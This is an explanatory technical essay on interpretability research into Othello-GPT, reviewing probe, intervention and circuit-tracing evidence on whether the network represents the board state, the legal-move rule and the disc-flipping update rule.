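# Representing the current state versus representing the rules that update it

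## State, update rule and legality rule: the distinction and the tools

A neural network trained only to continue sequences can learn information about whatever produced them. The most closely studied example, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers can read the board position out of its internal numbers. This leaves open whether the network also represents the rules of the game.

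People easily confuse the current state with the rules that update it, because the phrase "world model" covers both. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, a world model includes the state of the environment and the effect of each action on it. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often mean only the state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition of this narrower kind, which requires a representation of the current state and leaves the results of actions to later work. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the phrase in the same way. So researchers can report a world model inside a network without establishing whether the network also contains the rules.

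### Othello as a state and two rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* requires each new disc to outflank at least one opposing disc. Outflanked discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the outflanked discs. A player must move if able to outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn.

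Chawla and colleagues write a game in this family as a triple, g = (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board. The legality rule V takes a board and returns the set of moves a player may make on it. The update rule U takes a move and a board and returns the next board.

The state is whatever V and U need as input: the facts about a system at one moment that, together with the next input, determine what follows. In Othello these are the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. (The notation leaves the turn implicit.)

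An opening move illustrates all three. Letters label the rows from top to bottom, and numbers label the columns from left to right. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White starts on D5 and E4. Black then plays E3.

```
   Before E3            After E3
   (Black to move)      (White to move)

     3 4 5 6              3 4 5 6
   C . . . .            C . . . .
   D . B W .            D . B W .
   E . W B .            E B B B .
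   F . . . .            F . . . .
```

Each diagram, with the note about whose turn it is, is a state. U turns the left state into the right one by placing a black disc on E3 and flipping E4, which now lies between E3 and E5. V takes the right state and returns White's legal replies, D3, F3 and F5. Each reply traps a black disc between the new white disc and White's one remaining disc, on D5.

The legal moves depend on whose turn it is as well as on the discs. If Black could move again on the right-hand board, the legal moves would be C5, C6 and D6, none of which is legal for White. Once the board and the turn are known, the earlier moves don't affect which moves are legal. The sequences E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 pass through different boards but reach the same one, and White may then play D3 or F5 in both cases.

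V and U share most of their content in Othello. Take an empty square s and one of the eight directions d. Let n(s, d) be the number of opposing discs in the unbroken run that starts next to s and ends at a disc of the mover's own colour, and let it be zero if there is no such run. Then:

- V allows a move on s exactly when n(s, d) is greater than zero for at least one direction.
- U places the disc and flips n(s, d) discs in every direction.

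Anyone who can apply U can therefore recover V by trying each empty square and checking whether any discs flip. Recovering U from V is harder, because a list of legal squares does not specify which discs each move would flip. This close tie between U and V is a feature of Othello, and Chawla and colleagues also build games with changed rules.

### From a list of moves to a prediction

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its input is a sequence of tokens, one per move. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled before play begins. The tokens are numbered along the rows, so A4 is token 4, H6 is token 58 and Black's E3 is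 token 33. The input doesn't indicate that token 33 lies directly below token 27 (D3), so the network has to learn the board's geometry from the games.

Training adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a high probability to the move that came next. In the version that most later work uses, the moves are random legal ones, so the ideal output after E3 is a probability of one third each for D3, F3 and F5 and zero for every other move. The training score therefore depends directly on whether the output agrees with V, but only indirectly on U, when a flipped disc changes which later moves are legal.

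Inside the network, each token first becomes a vector, here a list of 512 numbers. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the sequence, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at move 10 can take up something about move 3. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. An MLP consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, if the result is high enough, adds its own fixed pattern back in. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps as sums, given here in slightly simplified notation:

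x_mid = x + (outputs of all attention heads, reading x)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the MLP, reading x_mid)

After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest position into a score for each of the 60 possible moves.

This design limits how the network can apply an update rule, because an attention head can read only what earlier positions held when they entered its own layer. Suppose the network finishes working out the board after move 20 in layer 6. The computation for move 21 can read that board in layer 7 at the earliest, and the computation for move 22 would need a later layer still. The network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that updated the board move by move would need about as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

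### Probes, interventions and ablations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. To build one for square E4, a researcher runs the network on many games and saves the residual stream at some layer. An ordinary Othello program supplies the true contents of E4 after each move. The probe learns to predict black, white or empty from the saved vectors, and the researcher tests it on games it has not seen. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe first passes the numbers through a small layer of its own.

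The input contains all the moves, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from them even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and run comparisons, such as training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights or directly on the input. Li and colleagues (2025) build the second comparison into their definition, under which a network has learned a world model only if an equally simple function of the raw input could not produce it.

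Some facts fail that test. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li and colleagues (2022) note, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The square's colour is a much more informative target for a probe, since any later move might flip it. The same problem arises outside games. For a smooth physical system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state, so a probe that finds the state inside a network trained on such readings may have found something that was already in the data.

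Even a good probe establishes only a correlation. To test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose they edit the activations for the board after E3 so that the probe reports E4 as white instead of black. Under V, F3 is no longer legal for White on the edited board, because the only disc between F3 and D5 is now White's own. C4, E2 and E6 become legal, while D3 and F5 stay legal. If the network's predictions change from the old set of legal moves to the new one, the edited activations helped produce them. Such a match would be hard to attribute to memory, because no legal game passes through the edited board (after one move Black always has four discs and White one).

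There are two common ways to make the edit. Li and colleagues (2022) adjust the activations in small steps until their probe's output matches the desired board. Nanda and colleagues add a vector that points towards the new value. Both groups edit several layers, because a later layer can otherwise bring back information that the edit missed.

An ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average. Chawla and colleagues set the output of one component after another to zero and measure how far a chosen quantity falls. A large fall means that the network depends on the component for that quantity, either directly or through later components that needed its output, but a small fall is harder to interpret because other components may make up for the loss. Neither result shows what the component computes. To learn that, researchers have to examine the inputs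 that activate it and what it adds to the residual stream.

### Five claims about what a network has learned

With these tools it is possible to separate several things that someone might mean by saying that a network "has learned Othello". In rough order of strength:

1. The network's activations contain the state, in a form that a simple probe can decode.
2. The network uses that state to produce its output.
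3. The network's outputs match V on the states tested.
4. The network computes each state from the state before it and the move.
5. The network carries out V or U by a general rule, meaning one procedure, shorter than a list of its instances, that it reuses for every square, direction or state.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Li and colleagues (2025) describe a simple way a decodable state could go unused. The activations at some layer could fall into two blocks, with the board held in the first and later layers reading only the second. A probe on the first block could then decode the board perfectly, even though erasing that block would not change the output.

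A successful intervention closes that gap, but it may show only a partial influence. Li and colleagues (2025) discuss a network that writes product reviews one character at a time, in which a single neuron tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. Fixing the neuron's value changes the tone of the text, but the neuron does not determine which character comes next. A board representation could likewise shift the predictions in the right direction while other parts of the network determine many of the moves.

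Matching V concerns only outputs, so a system can do it without representing the state. A tic-tac-toe program could look up every possible sequence of moves in a table. Its predictions would be perfect, but it would contain no board to decode. The order of the list is therefore not strict, since the third claim can be true where the first is false. Othello has far too many possible games for such a table, but a test still covers only a sample of them. A test can also miss mistakes about the board. If a disc doesn't currently affect any legal move, the network could have its colour wrong and still give a perfect answer.

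We also can't tell from correct outputs how the network arrived at the state. For example, a player can track whose turn it is by switching between Black and White after every move, which is a small update rule. As long as nobody passes, a network can get the same answer by checking whether the position in the sequence is odd or even, without using whose turn it was before. The network could similarly compute the colours of the discs on each board afresh from the full list of moves. An 8-layer transformer has too few layers to update one finished board after another through a long game, so if it contains anything like U, it must be in a less literal form.

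The last claim concerns how a network computes an answer, which is separate from whether the answer is right. The statement "if D3 is empty, D4 is black and D5 is white, White may play D3" is a local heuristic, meaning a computation whose condition names particular squares or cases and which applies only to them. This one is always correct. A large enough collection of such heuristics would reproduce V exactly, and so would the eight-direction test above, which is a general rule. Correct predictions alone therefore can't show which one a network uses. A researcher would have to examine the components that compute the answer, or test the network on squares and boards left out of its training, where a general rule would still work but a collection of separate cases might not. A network could also use a general procedure for flipping discs and a long list of cases for legal moves, or the reverse.

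## Editing the board inside Othello-GPT: what the experiments show and what they leave open

Most of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents and uses the board state comes from two sets of experiments. Li and colleagues (2022) trained the network, decoded the board state from its activations and edited it. Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler encoding of the same board state and an easier way to edit it. Both groups judged an edit by the legal moves the network predicted afterwards, so their results bear more on the legality rule V than on the update rule U.

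### Legal moves without memorised games

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network. They trained the championship version on 80% of about 140,000 games that people had played to win, collected from two online archives. For the synthetic version, they generated 20 million training games of random legal moves and about 3.8 million more for testing.

The researchers then checked, at each move of the test games, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The version trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the version trained on championship games 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. The synthetic version had seen nearly 180 times as many games as the championship version, and random play also reaches many positions that good players avoid. The test is lenient, because a network can pass it by finding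 one legal move and missing all the others.

To test whether the network had simply memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was only 0.02%, which recall of whole games can't explain. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this network may still have seen some of the same boards, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

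### Reading the board

The first probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7% on the version trained on synthetic games and 9.4% on the version trained on championship games, but their error on the random network was still about 26%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network held the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

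Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With this mine/yours coding, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. Linear probes on the same network reached only about 75% with black/white labels.

The black/white and mine/yours codings contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is, so a probe for "black" has to reverse how it reads the mine/yours label after every move. A probe with a hidden layer can do this, but a single weighted sum can't. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports the same mine/yours coding and notes that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. A network that codes the board this way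 can therefore find legal moves for both players with the same computation.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, regard the linear result as settling whether the decoded board came from the network or from the probe.

### Changing the board

For each edit, Li and colleagues choose a partly played game, one square and its new contents. They change the activations only at the latest move, starting at a chosen layer and repeating the change after each later layer so that the network does not undo it.

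In one example, the researchers changed the colour of C4 after layer 5, but one layer later the probe found the original colour again. Edits to the same square at later layers lasted. Editing five layers, starting with layer 4, worked best. Much earlier, the network has not yet formed a reliable board, and edits that start very late leave too little computation for the new board to change the predicted moves.

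In half of the benchmark's 2,000 cases, the edited board could not occur in a legal game. If N moves are legal on the edited board, Li and colleagues take the network's N most probable moves and count as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. For comparison, they score the network's unedited predictions against the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark. They added the vectors that their linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square.

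| Experiment | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, the same after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Both lists contain N moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the cases contained any mistake, or at most 3% for the unreachable boards. However, the scoring supplies N, so it does not test whether the network's output clearly separates legal moves from illegal ones.

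Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of a given move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move flipped a run of several discs, only the first disc in the run mattered. V requires this, because if the second disc belonged to the mover, the run would end sooner and the move would still be legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network trained to predict good moves.

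Each of these edits changes only one square. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and replaced the whole board. He took a board from a different game, used the linear probe in reverse to calculate 512 numbers for it, and overwrote the residual stream at the latest move with them. This discards anything in the stream that the probe does not capture. When he did this after layer 4, the network still clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones, though its probabilities were less even than usual. Across about 28,000 such replacements, the error was lowest for those made after layers 4 and 5. The decoded board therefore seems to supply most of what the later layers need to choose a legal move.

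Edits can also change more than intended. When Baldwin changed the disc on A1, the probe's reading of B2 also changed, and the network gave B4 a low probability. This was wrong for the board he intended but consistent with the board as the probe now read it.

Late in the game, the network may not predict legal moves from its representation of the board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, the moves were increasingly often right at an earlier layer than the board. This was also true when they checked only the squares that make each legal move possible. Yet edits after move 30 still worked, as the last row of the table shows. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, and that some of these don't need the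 whole board. As the board fills up, for example, it may often be enough to know which squares are empty and what lies next to them.

### Boards that the network contains but does not use

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of the network on random games. The smallest had one layer with one attention head, and 94.9% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe decoded the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full-size network, where it classified about 91% of squares correctly.

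Hazineh and colleagues then tested whether the networks used this decodable board to choose moves. They took a partly played game and two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the network on the game with B played. At one layer, they edited the activations so that the probe reported the board that A would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should resemble those it gives after A. This happened in an 8-layer network, but only when the edit was in the middle layers and fairly early in the game. A 4-layer network with one head behaved similarly. The edit had little effect in one-layer networks, and Hazineh and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board to choose moves.

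That conclusion may be too strong. After its only layer, a one-layer network only converts the residual stream into a score for each move, and each score is a weighted sum. A weighted sum can't compute V, which requires an opposing disc on one square *and* a disc of the mover's own further along the same line. The layer must therefore have already done any work on legality, so editing the stream after it is too late whether or not the network used a board. A fairer test would edit the stream between the attention heads and the MLP, while the layer is still computing.

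The 8-layer network is a clearer example. In its last two layers, the probe decodes 99.5% of squares correctly, as well as anywhere in the network, yet edits there barely change the predicted moves. Apparently the network has already used the board state by then, and no later computation depends on the copy that remains in the residual stream.

### Replications in other networks

The basic result doesn't depend on one set of weights. In *othello gpt 0*, Wong (2025) trained a 6-million-parameter network on a 6×6 board. The network predicted legal moves 99.97% of the time, and linear probes could again decode the position.

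Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 2 million games, they did so between about 8% and 17% of the time.

When Yuan and Søgaard had the models produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They interpret this as difficulty with planning ahead, but playing two legal moves requires no planning. If the first move is legal, the second is an ordinary next-move prediction, so the size of the increase is hard to explain. It could reflect trouble with U, or second-move errors unrelated to how the model tracks the board.

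Yuan and Søgaard's main new evidence is the similarity between models. They learned a linear map from the final-layer activations of one model to those of another, and the similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger support for a learned board than the earlier probes. It is weaker in one important respect, because two models can share a structure that isn't the board, and Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations to see whether the predictions changed. They also ran the comparison on models trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, those models chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so models can have similar activations without having learned the rules well.

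### What a successful edit says about the legality rule

An edit replaces the network's computed board and leaves the later layers to predict the next move. When the predicted moves fit the new board, the output of those layers matches V's for that board. The benchmark shows this for a large sample of boards, including many that can't have appeared in training. This is good evidence that the network uses its board and usually derives the right set of legal moves from it.

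The editing experiments are much weaker evidence about how the network works out legal moves from the board. In the earlier example, changing E4 to white after Black's E3 makes C4 legal for White. The edited board as a whole is impossible, but ordinary games often have an empty C4 above a black D4 and a white E4. A network with a separate heuristic for those three squares would therefore classify C4 as legal, just as a network with a general rule for all lines and directions would.

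In most impossible boards that differ from a real one by a single disc, the whole position is new, but most of the short lines that decide which moves are legal also occur in real games. A network built from pattern neurons, each active for a few configurations that make a particular move legal, could therefore pass the benchmark.

van Duijn and colleagues take a more favourable view of the Othello-GPT experiments. They distinguish evidence about a network's behaviour, evidence about what its activations encode, and evidence that the network uses what it encodes, which they call mechanistic. They count Othello-GPT as evidence at all three levels. On these definitions they are right, and few other claims about what a language model represents have support of all three kinds. They also describe a strong sense of "world model", which requires one coherent model that the network uses and that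 supports generalisation to new situations, and they suggest that a network trained on enough random Othello games can have one.

The word "mechanistic" may mislead readers. Many would expect it to mean an account of how the network computes its answer, which board edits don't provide. Neither the three-level scheme nor the strong sense of "world model" specifically requires a network to work out each board from the one before it. A reader could accept everything that van Duijn and colleagues conclude about Othello-GPT and still not know whether it contains anything like U.

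### Editing the board and then playing on

The edit benchmark does not test the update rule (U). Li and colleagues change the board at the latest position and score one prediction, so no disc has to flip after the edit. A program that could find the legal moves on a board (V) but had no update rule would get a perfect score if it were given each board.

One of Baldwin's experiments comes a little closer to testing whether the network can turn an edited board into the next one. He changed the network's internal record of whose turn it was, and the later layers then worked out a different board to match, though imperfectly. In one example the network predicted nearly the right set of moves, but gave two illegal ones the same high probability. This shows that the network uses its record of the turn to work out the board. However, the network was still working from the original list of moves,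 so the experiment doesn't show whether it can update an edited board.

A direct test would edit the board at one move, feed in another move without further editing, and check whether the new board follows from the edited one. Suppose Black opens with E3 and White replies D3. White now has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black on E3, E4 and E5. The researchers would then edit the activations at White's move so that they represent E5 as white, and feed in C3 for Black, which is legal on both boards.

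In the real game C3 flips two discs: D3, which lies between C3 and E3, and D4, which lies between C3 and E5. On the edited board E5 is white, so C3 flips only D3. There are three simple outcomes:

```
   The edit has       E5 stays white,       U applied to
   no effect          flips as in the       the edited board
                      real game

     3 4 5              3 4 5                 3 4 5
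   C B . .            C B . .               C B . .
   D B B W            D B B W               D B W W
   E B B B            E B B W               E B B W

   White may play:    White may play:       White may play:
   D2 F3 F5           B2 D2 E2 F3           B2 D2 E2 F2 F3 F4
```

Researchers need to choose the position carefully because the network might carry the edited colour of E5 forward while working out the flips from the original moves. With a less careful test, they could mistake this middle outcome for an update of the edited board. Here they can distinguish the two by checking F2 and F4, where White may play only if D4 is still white. A probe on D4 would provide a second check. One position would be weak evidence, so they would need to repeat the test on many boards where the three outcomes differ.

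If the third outcome were the usual one, the network would be taking an edited board and a move and producing the board that U requires. That would be the first evidence of this kind for U, but it wouldn't show whether the network used a general rule or many local ones. If the edit had no effect, the natural explanation would be that the network works out each board afresh from the list of moves, which would not be surprising given its eight layers. The network might still apply a general rule for flipping discs, but to the list of moves instead of to a stored board.

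A test could also fail because the edit was made too early or too late in the network. An edit after layer 5 can't influence the next position before layer 6, and by then the board at that position is nearly complete. Earlier edits leave more layers to use the change, but they are less stable. Baldwin found that when he replaced the board too early, it mostly reverted to the one implied by the real moves. Researchers would therefore have to try several layers, and perhaps also edit the boards at earlier moves.

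The post *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* proposes that attention heads copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, so the network then only has to place the new disc and flip the right ones. If this is correct, the heads might carry an edited colour to the next move along with the others.

A brief web search turned up no published run of this test, although someone may have done it. The evidence about U so far is less direct. It starts from the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped.

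## How Othello-GPT works out which discs have flipped

To reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves, a network has to work out which squares are occupied, who placed each disc and which discs have changed colour since. The first two follow almost directly from the move list. Flips are harder to work out because whether a disc flips depends on the colours of other discs in the same line, which earlier flips may have changed.

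*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe given only the record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips, classifies 80.8% of squares correctly in mine/yours coding. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations classifies 98.6% correctly. The network therefore contains a lot of information about the effects of the update rule U, and researchers have traced parts of the computation that produces it.

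### Recording which squares are occupied

Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. By the end of layer 0, the network has nearly finished recording which squares are occupied.

The research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a "move detector" neuron in layer 0 for each of the 60 playable squares. Each neuron is active only when someone has just played on its square, and it pushes the probe's reading of that square away from "empty".

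Attention heads supply the earlier moves. Head 0.2 (head 2 in layer 0) brings in the move before the latest one, and head 0.3 brings in the move before that. Other heads in the same layer attend to all of one player's earlier moves and could supply the rest of the game, but the note doesn't test this.

Nanda and colleagues had already found more general evidence in the network's weights. For each playable square, they calculated what the heads in layer 0 add to the stream after a move there, and compared this with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before the layer 0 heads acted, and 98.9% immediately afterwards.

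Some of this work may be redundant. In the 6×6 network described in the previous section, one head in layer 2 mostly tracks whether D5 is occupied. It attends to the move D5 if someone has played it, and to the first position in the sequence otherwise. But probes could already decode every occupied square before layer 2. The researcher who found the head could not explain why the network has it, and did not ablate it to see whether it matters.

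### A neuron for column 4

The most detailed account of how Othello-GPT computes colours concerns a single neuron. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a second note from the same project, begins with one early move in one game. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After layer 1 it correctly gave "yours", meaning that the disc belonged to the player who had just moved. (The note uses "theirs" for "yours".)

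Almost all the change came from the MLP in layer 1, and about 37% of it came from neuron 421 in that layer (L1N421). Whenever this neuron is active, it pushes the readings of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The latest move in the example was A4, at the top of the same column.

The first guess at the neuron's rule was simple: if A4 was just played, the discs below it become "yours". Across a set of 50 games, this rule would have been wrong about B4 or C4 in 13. In 6 of those games, B4 or C4 was empty. In the other 7, at least one of them still belonged to the player about to move. The neuron was inactive in the 6 games with an empty square and active in all the others, including the 7 where it wrongly pushed B4 or C4 towards "yours". The revised rule is therefore that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

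The note traces how the network checks the first two conditions:

1. When someone plays A4, the vector for that move and A4's move detector, L0N260, both help to activate L1N421.
2. If B4 is still empty, another neuron in layer 0, L0N377, is also active and prevents L1N421 from firing.
3. If someone has already played B4, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 bring that information to the current position and keep L0N377 silent. L1N421 can then fire.

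This explains five of the six silent cases. In the sixth, the empty square was C4, and the author did not trace how the network detects that C4 is empty.

Even in the original example, the circuit explains only 20–25% of the change in C4's reading, because the signals from A4 supplied about 60% of L1N421's activation and L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change. Two more neurons, which are also active after A4 and push several squares in the column the same way, supplied about another 30% of the MLP's contribution. Most of the remaining input to L1N421 came about evenly from the attention heads in layer 0, and the author did not interpret it.

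In the 7 games where L1N421 pushed the wrong way, later layers corrected the mistake, and the probe's readings were all right by layer 4. In one of these games, the probe gave "yours" for both B4 and C4 after layer 2, gave no clear reading after layer 3 and correctly gave "mine" after layer 4.

The tracing is careful, but the author revised the rule to fit the same 50 games and did not test it on new ones. The method measures each component's contribution, but the author did not switch L1N421 off to see how the board changes.

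### How the neuron's rule differs from the flipping rule

Suppose Black plays A4. White moves next, so a push towards "yours" is a push towards black. The table compares U with the note's rule for L1N421, for several arrangements of the squares below A4. Where nothing flips in column 4, A4 must be legal because it flips discs along another line.

| B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | Discs that flip in column 4 | Push from L1N421 |
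|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | black | black | B4, C4 | Correct for all three squares |
| white | white | white | black | B4, C4, D4 | Correct for all three squares |
| white | black | white | black | B4 | Wrong for D4 |
| black | white | black | black | None | Wrong for C4 |
| white | white | white | empty | None | Wrong for all three squares |
| empty | white | black | black | None | None |

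To apply U in this direction, the network would need to find an unbroken run of white discs starting at B4 with a black disc at the end. The neuron's condition doesn't include the colours of the discs or the end of the run, and the neuron pushes the same three squares however long the run is.

The rule is still useful, since its push was right for B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games where the neuron was active. That count leaves out mistakes about D4, such as the one in the third row of the table, so it may slightly overstate the rule's accuracy.

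L1N421 is a clear example of a local heuristic. It applies to one move and one direction, and the researchers report that it does not carry over to other parts of the board. A general rule for flipping would work the same way from A5 or from the left edge.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes this neuron as part of a circuit for the flanking rule that fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. This description makes the neuron sound closer to U than it is. Every legal move flanks discs in some direction, but L1N421 fires even when A4 flanks none in column 4.

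*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a computation that comes closer to U in a smaller network, with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. The paper uses sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In the game it examines, White placed a disc at move 6, Black placed one next to it at move 7, and White flipped the black disc at move 8 by playing on its other side.

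The attention heads in layer 0 brought together all three discs and their colours. The MLP in layer 1 then combined them, like an AND gate, to register that the middle disc had flipped. This computation uses the colour of the flipped disc and the disc at the end of the run, neither of which is in L1N421's rule.

It was also an easy case. All three discs still had the colours they were placed with, so the network could get their colours from who had played them. If the disc at the end of the run had flipped several times, the network would need its current colour instead. He and colleagues do not claim that the same computation happens in other games.

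### What the "flipped" direction shows

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify each square as flipped or not flipped by the latest move. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs that the probe finds with the share of its "flipped" predictions that are correct. The score rises from 0.75 at layer 0 to 0.97 at layer 5. The accuracy of the board probe rises over the same layers, so the network does not seem to finish working out the flips before it works out the board.

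The direction this probe learned also affects the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped, subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 without the edit to 0.486 with it. This effect is substantial, though weaker than that of the edits to "mine" and "yours".

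Nanda and colleagues call the result unexpected. The flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the current one. A program that updated the board move by move would use that difference, but the network has too few layers to update the board that way through a whole game. The researchers regard the result as a hint about how the network computes the board.

But a probe might find flipped discs even if the network had no separate record of them. In mine/yours coding, an unflipped disc changes its label after every move, but a flipped disc keeps its label. Suppose Black's move flips one white disc and leaves another alone. Before the move, both discs are "yours", because Black is about to play. After it, White is about to play, so the flipped disc, now black, is still "yours", while the other disc has become "mine". If the residual stream contained both the old board and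 the new one, a linear probe could identify the flipped discs as those on squares that are "yours" on both boards.

One researcher trained probes on the 6×6 network to decode the board before the latest move, and they were almost as accurate as the probes for the current board. Another probe could decode which discs the latest move had captured. Any two of the previous board, the current board and the captured discs are enough to work out the third, so decoding all three does not establish which the network computes first.

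*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives a general warning that a probe may compute a feature from simpler ones instead of reading it out. The edits by Nanda and colleagues only partly address this worry. If the "flipped" direction partly consisted of the "yours" direction, subtracting the "flipped" direction would also change the colour on the current board, and that alone could change the predicted moves.

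Even if the network keeps a separate record of flips, that record is only part of the output of U. The network could produce it with a general rule, a long list of heuristics like L1N421's, or a mixture. The "flipped" probe is more useful for finding out which of these it uses, because researchers can check what individual neurons contribute to the probe's output. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses the probe this way to test descriptions of neurons.

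Cao and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the decoded board changes as U requires. They collected 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc. For each, they found another legal move the same player could have made that leaves that disc unflipped and neither places nor flips any disc in line with it. They then ran the network on both versions of the game and compared the probe's readings of the disc.

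The readings differed by 13.98 logits, a factor of about a million in the probe's odds that the disc was "mine" rather than "yours". The two versions are identical up to the latest move, so that move must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that the network gets single flips right in the middle of the game (the test covers moves 10 to 34). The test doesn't show how the network computes them, or whether it starts from the previous board or from the list of moves.

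### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs don't flip on any given move, so a network that had already worked out earlier boards could reuse most of the disc colours. A bachelor's thesis project examined this possibility and made the proposal mentioned in the previous section, that attention heads copy the colours and MLPs make the changes.

Most heads in Othello-GPT attend mainly either to moves by the player about to move or to moves by the opponent. This suits mine/yours coding, because the labels copied from only one of the two players' moves have to be reversed. The heads usually give more weight to recent moves, and their attention hardly varies from game to game. Much of their computation therefore resembles a weighted average of each disc's recent colours, with extra weight on the moves where the disc flipped.

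In one example, the residual stream at position 19 represents D3 as "yours" at the start of layer 1. The attention heads change it to "mine", apparently because D3 had flipped at position 16. The MLP in layer 1 then marks D3 as flipped and changes it back to "yours", which is correct because the latest move flips that disc.

To test the idea more widely, the student kept only the residual stream's average and its components along the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions. The student then calculated what the attention heads would add from this input alone, and decoded the colours from the result. Over 64,000 games, these colours matched those decoded from the real attention output on 81.8% of occupied squares, compared with 50% for guessing between two colours. For some combinations of layer, move number and square, agreement reached 97%. Using only the "flipped" direction still gave 76.8%.

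The 81.8% comes from comparing the proposal with the output of the attention heads, not with the true board, so it measures how well the proposal describes one component of the network. The student calls the proposal a rough approximation and notes that the network does something more complicated. The test also left out the direction for a disc a player has just placed.

He and colleagues found a similar division of labour in their smaller network. In the game with the white–black–white line, one head in layer 2 brought in a colour from an earlier white move, and another brought in colours from the preceding black move. The network combined these colours with the flip that layer 1 had computed. He and colleagues suggest that heads may also bring in outdated colours, which newer information about flips usually corrects.

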